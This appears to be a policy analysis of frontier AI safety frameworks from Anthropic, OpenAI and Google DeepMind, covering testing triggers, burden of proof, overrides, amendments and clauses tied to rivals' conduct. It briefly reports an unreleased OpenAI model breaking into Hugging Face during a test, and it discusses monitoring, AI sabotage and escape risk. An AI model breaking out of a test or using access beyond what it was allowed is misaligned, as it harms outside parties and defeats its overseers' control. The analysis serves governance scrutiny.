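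Anthropic's record offers some support for this. Its first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic concluded that the level of ability it had chosen did not require them. It also dropped a rule to spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's full abilities, because specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

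Another advantage of a list, however, is that people notice when a company shortens it. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers did not depend on theft. Whether or not that was right, Anthropic had to change the text and record the change. If the policy had instead required a strong argument that the risk was low, Anthropic could have excluded those insiders in the argument without changing the policy.

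An outcome standard can also be specific. Anthropic's recommendations name the attackers a developer must consider. For known biological weapons, these are individuals and relatively small teams. For automated research, they include teams backed by the most capable states and insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". The list is demanding, and a reader could easily see if a developer's argument ignored one of these attackers. However, the standard does not specify how convincing the argument has to be. It also relies on the same vague word as the threshold. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons when it can "significantly" help, and safeguards are adequate when users are not "significantly" more likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who counts only large effects as significant will classify fewer models as dangerous and also accept weaker safeguards.

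Anthropic has found a better compromise for its current models. It promises that its classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) will be "at least as robust as" the first version. Anthropic can replace the technology at any time, and a tester could check the promise by attacking the old and new versions in the same way.

OpenAI's framework falls between a list of safeguards and an outcome standard. For High capability, it sets out claims that would show a risk is under control, for example that malicious users cannot get the model to help them, and gives examples of "potential safeguards" that could support each claim. The examples show what OpenAI has in mind, but OpenAI could comply without using any of them.

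OpenAI specifies much less for the Critical tier, although that tier covers the most dangerous models. It describes the abilities that would make a model Critical but has not written the standard that its safeguards must meet before halted development can resume. Halting is sensible when OpenAI does not know what would be safe. But it would then be writing the conditions for resuming work when it most wanted to resume, and the current text gives no basis for judging whether those conditions were too low.

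Anthropic acknowledges the same difficulty in its own approach, saying that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

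## Who judges the risk and what triggers a test

For now, each developer judges its own models. Suppose a developer has trained a model that may be better at biology than any it has released. The table shows how three frameworks would handle this model, and an asterisk marks each step that depends on what the developer itself determines, believes or forecasts. The Google DeepMind column describes version 3.0 of the company's framework, which has since been superseded.

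| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an assessment | A report due every three to six months, or the release of a "significantly more capable" model* | A planned deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold* | Regular tests of its most powerful models |
| Who interprets the results | Its own experts, who draft the report* | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders* | Its own staff, with outside experts if it sees a need* |
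| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer* | The chief executive or a delegate* | An internal governance body* |
| Who can object | Staff, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and sometimes outside reviewers | Staff, the advisory group and a board committee | The governance body, by rejecting the case for release |

At Anthropic, the board and the Trust normally receive a risk report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Staff can comment on the draft, and the company sends their comments to the board with the report. Staff can also report suspected violations of the policy, either anonymously or by name, and can report them to someone other than the officer. But an employee who thinks the chief executive misread the evidence has no violation to report, because the policy leaves that judgement to him.

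OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance, for each one, a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Reaching that score prompts a decision but does not determine the outcome. The advisory group also uses "holistic judgment", and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper study. The group then recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

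Google DeepMind set alert levels below the dangerous level on its tests and looked more closely at any model that reached one. Before general release, the governance body had to accept a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

### Four kinds of trigger

None of these people has anything to judge until something starts an assessment. Developers have used four kinds of trigger.

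A calendar interval is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check, but a model can improve a great deal between test dates. Growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, is more closely linked to ability. Developers usually measure "effective compute", which also accounts for better algorithms. This measure can miss improvements made after training, such as better tools, and outsiders rarely know the figure.

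A new release is visible to everyone, but a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it. OpenAI therefore also covers internal agents that represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". This rule relies on the last kind of trigger, the developer's own judgment that a model is much more capable. That trigger can apply to any model at any time, but only if the developer notices the improvement.

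A developer could miss a significant improvement, as in this invented example. In January it publishes a risk analysis of model A. In March it finishes model B, which does only slightly better on general tests of coding and reasoning, so nobody considers it significantly more capable. But model B was trained on far more laboratory protocols and is much better at working out why an experiment with a virus failed. A biology test would have revealed this, but the developer does not run one because the general tests gave no sign of a significant improvement.

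If model B were public, the next scheduled report under Anthropic's policy would cover it. That could take about seven months, since reports can be six months apart and each may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. An internal model might never appear in a report, because Anthropic has to include one only if it has determined that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already covered. Models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research always meet this condition.

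The policy requires Anthropic to compare a new public model with models whose risks it has already analysed publicly, so a series of small improvements would eventually count as a significant one.

OpenAI had a similar failure in 2026, with monitoring rather than testing. During a test, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

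OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Someone still has to judge whether a model is at least as capable as Sol, but no longer has to predict whether a particular run will be dangerous.

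### How Anthropic loosened its testing terms

Anthropic's first policy called for new tests every three months and each time effective compute grew fourfold. It also set a 1% budget for drawing out a model's abilities and a sixfold safety buffer. Because the fourfold testing interval was smaller than the buffer, the next test would come before a model that had passed could become dangerous.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It replaced the 1% budget with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers. It also replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic no longer specified tests in advance, but it had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

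Anthropic said that the three-month interval had made its teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic disclosed in its review of the first year that it had already replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with ones it thought were stronger, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track its own compliance.

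Anthropic had good reason to drop the buffer, because it could not reliably measure one. The longer interval is harder to justify, since a company with more testers could test both often and thoroughly. Anthropic could also have kept the 1% budget as a minimum. Matching an attacker's efforts is a more relevant standard, but an auditor can check a budget far more easily than a guess about how hard terrorists would try.

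Version 3 removed the remaining numbers for testing, so the current policy has no compute trigger and no fixed interval between tests. The regular risk reports must give the evidence on each covered model's abilities, including test results. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but does not specify how much computing power or which techniques it will use.

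In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says some old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts" and welcomes their removal. Public reports give outsiders more to examine. But a developer can test badly and still publish on time, and the policy now has fewer terms that a reader could use to judge the testing inadequate.

### Who has to prove what

The affirmative case that Anthropic introduced in 2024 was demanding in that it required evidence that a model was safe. A framework can require a developer to act unless the developer can rule out danger, or to act only once there is evidence of danger. These two rules lead to opposite decisions only when the evidence is ambiguous.

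Suppose a model counts as dangerous if at least 60% of biology graduates can plan a certain procedure with its help (the figures are invented). The developer tests 80 graduates and 42 succeed, or 52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 63%. Since the true rate could be above or below 60%, a developer that has to rule out danger must add safeguards, while one that waits for evidence of danger can release the model as it is.

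The burden of proof also affects how carefully a developer wants to test. With 800 graduates and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to 49–56%, which rules out danger. A developer that has to rule out danger therefore has a reason to pay for the larger trial.

A developer that only has to act on proof of danger is better off with a small trial. With 20 graduates, at least 16 would have to succeed before the whole confidence interval lay above 60%, using the normal approximation. A model with a true success rate of 65%, which is above the danger threshold, would reach that score only about 12% of the time.

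Requiring developers to rule out danger has a drawback too, since they may burden harmless models with safeguards that get in the way of legitimate work. The problem grows as models improve and tests become less conclusive. Anthropic adopted a compromise as it became harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published such a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had determined that the model was below the threshold.

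The current frameworks divide the burden of proof. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met only "if we determine" that it is, which favours the developer when the evidence is mixed. Its threshold for sabotage by AI systems is more cautious and applies as soon as such sabotage is "plausible". Once a model crosses either threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the risk is low. OpenAI's advisory group likewise has to be "confident" in the safeguards before it recommends release.

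In August 2026 OpenAI went further than its framework clearly required. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development once a model has reached the Critical level or OpenAI forecasts that it will. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra, but it still paused internal work with the model unless that work met stricter security controls. Anthropic had similarly strengthened its safeguards in 2025 before it was sure they were necessary.

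OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for that conclusion before strengthening its controls, it would have worked with a Critical model under the weaker ones for another 25 days.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not anyone has found the model dangerous. The proposal appears in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that same month. But the company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

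### Judges with a stake in the answer

Developers defend their discretion by arguing that tests go out of date quickly and that experts have to weigh mixed evidence. For example, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the material in training.

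OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts test Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. A framework that tied the Critical level to an ExploitBench score would have left out the most informative evidence.

The objection is that the people weighing this evidence gain from a release. OpenAI's chief executive chooses the panel that advises on whether the company's model is safe. The panel is to "strive" for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable, but it means the panel has to weigh disruption to the company, and it has no matching instruction to err on the side of caution.

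OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra delayed a valuable product, so the decision does not suggest that the company simply gives itself the convenient answer. But in the same announcement OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol, and OpenAI has further layers of protection for requests that get through. The framework gives no figure that an outsider could use to judge whether this is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards mostly do not specify a level of assurance.

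One argument for letting developers judge themselves is that few outsiders have the access and experience to do it. Anthropic points out that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its risk reports, and describes its own arrangements as an experiment. The need for flexible tests is a weaker argument, because independent experts could also replace old tests and weigh mixed evidence.

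### What outside review adds

Reviewers can contribute calculations that the public version of a risk report doesn't allow. In its dispute with Anthropic over the pace of AI research, for example, METR needed the private version of the report to calculate its figure of 1.97.

Anthropic must obtain such a review only when two conditions hold. First, the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over its threshold for automated AI research. Second, the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that the published version omits too much for readers to meaningfully assess the conclusions. The biology model in the table would therefore not require outside review, however dangerous it was, unless it could also automate AI research. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of any report, although Anthropic may keep that review private.

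When a review does take place, the terms are fairly strong. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Between them they see the whole report, except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They may publish criticism of the company's conduct without revealing confidential information.

The main weakness is that reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They get it within a week of the board and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews earlier in future. For now, reviewers can embarrass the company, but the policy gives them no power to delay a release. A company that had carefully documented a bad decision could still get a perfect result in the separate annual check of procedures. GovAI, a research institute, values the reports for their transparency but notes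 that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

OpenAI promises less, agreeing to work with outside testers of a model's abilities only "if we deem" that a deployment warrants deeper testing and "when available and feasible". Outside tests of its safeguards have similar conditions, and the advisory group "may opt" to seek independent opinions. For Astra, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model, but under the framework it could have deemed this unnecessary.

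Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's. They could in principle question a decision while the company is still making it. But the arrangement is voluntary and is not in version 3.4 of the policy, so Anthropic could end it without breaching the policy. Amodei wants legislation to include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

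## Overrides, exceptions and the power to amend

If a developer's experts decide that a new model needs stronger safeguards than the company has ready, the company may still be able to release the model without breaching its framework. An executive could overrule the experts, or the company could invoke an exception, use a temporary measure in place of the required one, or rewrite the requirement.

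| Way out | Example | Who approves | Who must know | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | OpenAI, 2025: advice "goes to OpenAI Leadership for final decisions" | The chief executive or a delegate | The board's safety committee, which can demand reports | Yes |
| Exception | Anthropic, 2023: "a substantial loosening of these restrictions as an emergency response" | Apparently the board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Governments, and the public "to the extent possible" | No |
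| Interim measure | Anthropic, 2025: measures that are "faster or simpler to implement" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust | No |
| Amendment | Anthropic, 2026: changes "approved by the Board" | The board, after consulting the Trust | The public, by the day the change takes effect | Yes |

### Overruling the advisers

Because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, a chief executive who releases a model against its advice has still followed the framework.

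OpenAI's board has more power than the company's Safety Advisory Group. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. But a release does not need the board's consent and goes ahead unless the board steps in. This matters most when directors learn late of a disagreement between the group and leadership. OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier model, but that promise does not clearly cover such disagreements.

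OpenAI is clear about who decides, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that frameworks often don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

Anthropic has no advisory panel for its chief executive to overrule. Version 2.2 of its policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". Version 3.4 does not guarantee them this advance notice, and neither version lets them block an ordinary release.

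The current policy contains one veto. The board and the Trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose. If the chief executive and the officer justify the same decision on other grounds, their own approval is enough.

### Emergencies and stopgaps

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its own restrictions substantially in "a situation of extreme emergency", after consulting governments. The policy's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help to prevent.

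Anthropic gave a narrow example but set no limit on how far or how long it could loosen the restrictions. The exception appeared among the rules for updating the policy, which suggests the board would have had to approve its use. By May 2025, the policy no longer contained the exception and instead had a footnote about less careful competitors.

The 2024 and 2025 versions also covered a more ordinary case, where a model turns out to need the ASL-3 safeguards before they are ready. The chief executive and the officer could approve interim measures if these provided "the same level of assurance". For a released model, Anthropic might block some answers or pass questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model. To prevent theft, it might store the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else.

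The exception was well designed on paper, because it changed the method but kept the standard. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. Anthropic expected to need these steps rarely. But the two people who judged whether an interim measure was equivalent would have had to order the withdrawal or deletion if they decided it wasn't, which gave them a strong reason to find it equivalent. There was also no deadline for replacing the interim measure.

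*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the 2024 text, judged this approach "slightly worse" than the 2023 rules. Under the 2023 rules, if Anthropic discovered that a deployed model was more capable than its tests had shown and could pass the tests for dangerous abilities, it had to stop deploying the model to new customers while it assessed the danger. The 2024 text had no such automatic freeze, but it was stricter about existing customers. In a safety emergency, the 2023 policy let them keep the model with "the minimum additional safeguards needed" for responsible service, whereas the later versions required protection equivalent to the full standard.

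Version 3.4 drops both the emergency exception and the interim-measures clause. Anthropic has less need of them now that it no longer promises a fixed set of safeguards for each future level of capability. A broader permission replaces them. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. Anthropic "should make a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk, but this condition does not apply to temporary changes.

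The old clause required an interim measure to be as good as the safeguard it replaced. Anthropic can now temporarily deviate to something weaker, as long as it reports the deviation, which may be months later. The main limit is Anthropic's separate promise to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are today.

### Why the power to amend matters most

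Exceptions come with conditions, but a power to amend may have none. If so, a company can use it in place of any other way of avoiding a commitment, and every commitment in the policy holds only until the company decides otherwise. In the invented promise about test T, management could raise the limit from 50% to 80% on 2 March and, the next day, release an unaudited model that had scored 60%.

How much a framework constrains a company therefore depends on how hard the framework is to change. If amendments took effect only after 90 days' notice, the same company would have to wait until 31 May, and its staff, customers and critics would have three months to object.

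Anthropic needs its board's approval to amend its framework, but the Trust cannot block a change and there is no minimum notice period. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect", but it may now update the text on the day they take effect.

A company that amends its policy also has less to admit than one that invokes an exception. In 2023, METR suggested that a company using an escape clause should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. A company that rewrites the requirement can instead argue that the new version is better.

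*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, defends amending the policy instead of keeping the old text until Anthropic had to invoke its escape clause. It argues that waiting would have left staff with two incompatible safety plans. It adds that invoking the clause would probably have alarmed nobody, and that other developers might have concluded that commitments "can be scrapped as soon as they're sufficiently inconvenient". On this view, it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but people should judge each change on its merits.

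Amendments can tighten a policy as well as loosen it, and the July 2026 revision did both. Anthropic now requires itself to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. But it no longer promises the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

A company is a poor judge of whether to change a requirement that is causing it trouble. In its 2024 compliance review, Anthropic found four kinds of shortfall and responded to three of them partly by changing its safety policy. In May 2025, the company changed a requirement just before having to meet it.

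### The May 2025 amendment

The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic replaced version 2.1 of its policy, which was six weeks old, with version 2.2. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time.

The only change listed for version 2.2 was to a footnote about insiders, and Anthropic called it "a minor revision" on its public page. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covered, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have missed the change.

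The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because Anthropic defined it by access rather than skill. An insider counted as sophisticated if they had continuing access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access, but Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights from the employees best placed to steal them.

Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers did not depend on theft. In its view, the danger with weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. The danger with automated research came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company.

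The argument about sabotage is reasonable, but the one about weapons is weaker. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely, but a single thief who posted the weights online could still give large numbers of people a model without safeguards.

Critics saw the timing as a sign that Anthropic had weakened the standard because it would soon have to meet it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account from inside the company, gives them some support. It says people disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed even technical employees with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which the post calls "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time" Anthropic had. Others believed the standard had never covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic would probably have met that weaker requirement even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems,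 a major part of its security work.

If the second group was right, the amendment only clarified what the policy already meant, but the old footnote's exclusion was narrower, and Anthropic's change log presents the wider one as new. If the first group was right, Anthropic could have delayed the release or found an interim measure that gave equal assurance. Amending the footnote was much easier than either. The timing does not prove that Anthropic amended the footnote for that reason, but a rule against changing a standard shortly before it applies would have removed the suspicion.

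### What developers explain

Google DeepMind's revision of its framework from version 2.0 (February 2025) to version 3.0 (September 2025) was much broader than Anthropic's change. In its announcement, the company described its additions, including a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and safety reviews before some large internal deployments. It also said it had sharpened its definitions of existing thresholds, but it did not show the old and new wording side by side or give a reason for each edit. Anthropic's change was more suspiciously timed but easier to examine, because the company identified the exact exclusion and defended it.

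OpenAI also gave a partial explanation when it removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. As a result, no level of persuasive ability can trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI listed five criteria for the risks it tracks, such as being measurable and severe, but did not say which of them persuasion failed to meet. Its advisory group reviews proposed amendments and leadership decides on them, so the executives the framework is supposed to constrain can also rewrite it.

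None of these three companies promises a minimum notice period, although California law now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. It argued that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment.

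Anthropic keeps the most useful records of the three. It publishes marked-up comparisons for several versions of its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report. But it lists no marked-up comparison for version 3.0, which made the largest changes. It explained that rewrite in a separate post.

Anthropic's summaries of its policy changes can omit important ones. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. In the change log for version 2.1, dated March 2025, it wrote that it had dropped this commitment because dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. It would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic's public page describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment, but not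 the one it replaced.

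## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

A safety policy may make a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do, so a developer that wants weaker safeguards may not need to amend the policy. Some clauses let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival is careless, while others require it to do more when its rivals are careful or far behind. Some thresholds count only the risk that a model adds to what already exists, so a rival's release can change whether the developer's next model counts as dangerous.

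### Loosening safeguards when a rival is careless

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI considers what it would do if another developer built or released a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to its own. Such a system could raise the risk of severe harm so much that OpenAI's safeguards would do little to reduce it. OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

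- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The conditions are fairly demanding, since they rule out a secret change and set a minimum. But that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, however weak they are. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 90 on some scale and the rival's rate 30, OpenAI could lower its own to 31 and still be more protective, limited only by its own assessment of the overall risk.

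OpenAI can also take careless rivals into account without meeting these conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The group could accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model was already available, and OpenAI could treat this as an ordinary judgement about sufficiency. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so readers might still find out. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

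Anthropic also had a loosening clause until February 2026. The exception in its 2023 policy covered only extreme emergencies, but the second version of the policy had a broader one in a footnote. According to GovAI, the footnote applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

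Anthropic could therefore have loosened its safeguards based on a forecast, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has already acted. GovAI notes that the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Many readers still took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

### Tightening safeguards when rivals are careful or behind

Before version 3 of its policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards for future models but reserved the right to lower them if competitors did less. It now promises weaker safeguards and will do more if competitors do too, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its competitors. It can now keep the weaker safeguards until it has evidence that obliges it to do more, whereas under the old policy it would have had to keep the stronger ones until it had grounds for lowering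 them.

Appendix A of version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework sets out three scenarios. A "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
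| Competitors are careful | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, or about the same | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

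Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival are each about to finish a highly capable model. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither of the scenarios that require a delay applies. This may be the most dangerous situation, but Anthropic deliberately chose not to require a delay here because it thinks pausing alone in such a race could make the world less safe, though it remains free to pause.

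The duty that comes with a lead is hard to trigger and easy to end, because it begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence about what its competitors cannot soon do, but ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the race is that close, such evidence will be rare.

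Developers also hide this evidence from one another. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If its rivals are equally secretive, Anthropic will struggle to learn how close they are.

The question now matters in practice because Anthropic has declared its research threshold met, based on models it expects to build. But the stock market filing of 10 November 2026 that Zinner quotes does not identify those models or give a date for them, so it does not establish whether a highly capable model is "imminent", as the first scenario in the table requires.

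The word "all" makes the scenario about careful competitors hard to satisfy. If four companies are close to a highly capable model, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each (an invented figure, with the chances assumed independent), it has only a 24% chance of getting it about all four. One careless company would remove the duty. Amodei also writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so Anthropic's duty could depend on whether a year counts as "soon".

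The scenario about a better safeguard is much easier to apply, because it concerns one competitor and one measure. If a rival found a filter that stopped twice as many jailbreaks with the same amount of compute, Anthropic would have to try seriously to match it. GovAI values this promise because it supports a "race to the top". But it is the weakest of the three duties, because Anthropic could release its next model before it had caught up.

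### Counting only the added risk

Meta's February 2025 framework based its highest risk threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this wording excludes a model that gives terrorists decisive help if a rival's model already gives them the same help. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be unique, even if no model that dangerous had existed before.

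OpenAI tracks only capabilities whose risks are "net new", but it measures them against a fixed 2021 baseline, so a rival's release in 2026 cannot make its next model look harmless by comparison. The 2023 baseline in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has the same effect.

Whether it makes sense to count only marginal risk depends on the type of harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model without safeguards raises the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 5%. A second, equally capable model might raise it only to 5.3%, since most people who would misuse it already have the first. The second model's marginal risk is small, at least while the first remains available. If the first developer later adds safeguards, the second model becomes the main danger.

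The argument is much weaker for AI systems that might escape human control, because each developer's systems could escape independently. If five developers each run a 2% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. The fifth developer adds 1.8 percentage points, almost as much as the first, even though the other four already run the same risk.

Anthropic does not build marginal risk into its thresholds, but it may use marginal risk to justify going ahead. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and its case for continuing rests partly on the risk that others already pose, its risk report has to cover four more subjects:

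- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if the argument plays "a major role" in the decision. Otherwise, the Responsible Scaling Officer needs only the chief executive's agreement. The policy does not define "a major role", and the officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer helps determine when the board and the Trust must approve.

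Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. This is more candid than OpenAI's promise to acknowledge a change in its safeguards, since a company can announce a change without admitting that its model is dangerous. But OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival it cites, a condition Anthropic does not attach to its marginal-risk argument.

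### A game with two developers

A simple game with invented numbers shows when these clauses help. Two developers, A and B, each start with 10 points and choose to be careful or careless. If only one is careful, it loses 4 points of business to the other. Both also lose 3 points for each developer that is careless, because a disaster would hurt the whole industry. The table gives A's points first.

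| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| A is careless | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by being careless, and the same is true for B. If both are careless, they get 4 points each instead of the 10 they would each get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the developers not bearing much of the harm they cause. If each careless developer cost both of them 5 points instead of 3, each would do better by being careful, and neither would need a promise from the other.

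Now suppose that A promises to be careful if B is, and careless otherwise. If B believes the promise and A can see what B does, B will get 10 points for being careful and 4 for being careless, so it will be careful. A could then gain a point by breaking its promise. But if they play again and B responds by being careless, A loses 6 points in the next round. A would then gain from breaking its promise only if it cared less than a sixth as much about the next round as about this one, even ignoring any later rounds.

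If both developers make this promise, they can both remain careful, but they can also both remain careless, because each can wait for the other to begin. Anthropic's scenario about careful competitors has the same weakness, because if every developer adopted it and did nothing more, none would have to go first. Anthropic responds that it intends to invest in demonstrating its own safety clearly enough for others to see.

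Uncertainty can break the promise even when everybody means to keep it. Let *p* be the chance that A recognises B's care when B is careful, and *q* the chance that A mistakes B for careful when B is careless. A matches whatever it thinks it sees. B can then expect:

- 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 7*p* points if it is careful
- 11*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 7*q* points if it is careless

B does better by being careful only if *p* − *q* is greater than 1/7, or about 14 percentage points. If A recognises care 70% of the time and is fooled 10% of the time, B expects 7.9 points from care and 4.7 from carelessness. With 50% and 40%, carelessness is slightly better, at 6.8 points against 6.5.

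Demanding very strong evidence does not necessarily help. Suppose A's standard is so strict that A is never fooled but recognises real care only 10% of the time. B then gets 3.7 points for being careful and 4 for being careless, because it would lose business by adopting safeguards and A would almost never respond to them. This is a reason to worry about Anthropic's requirement of strong evidence about every competitor, unless developers make their safeguards much easier to inspect.

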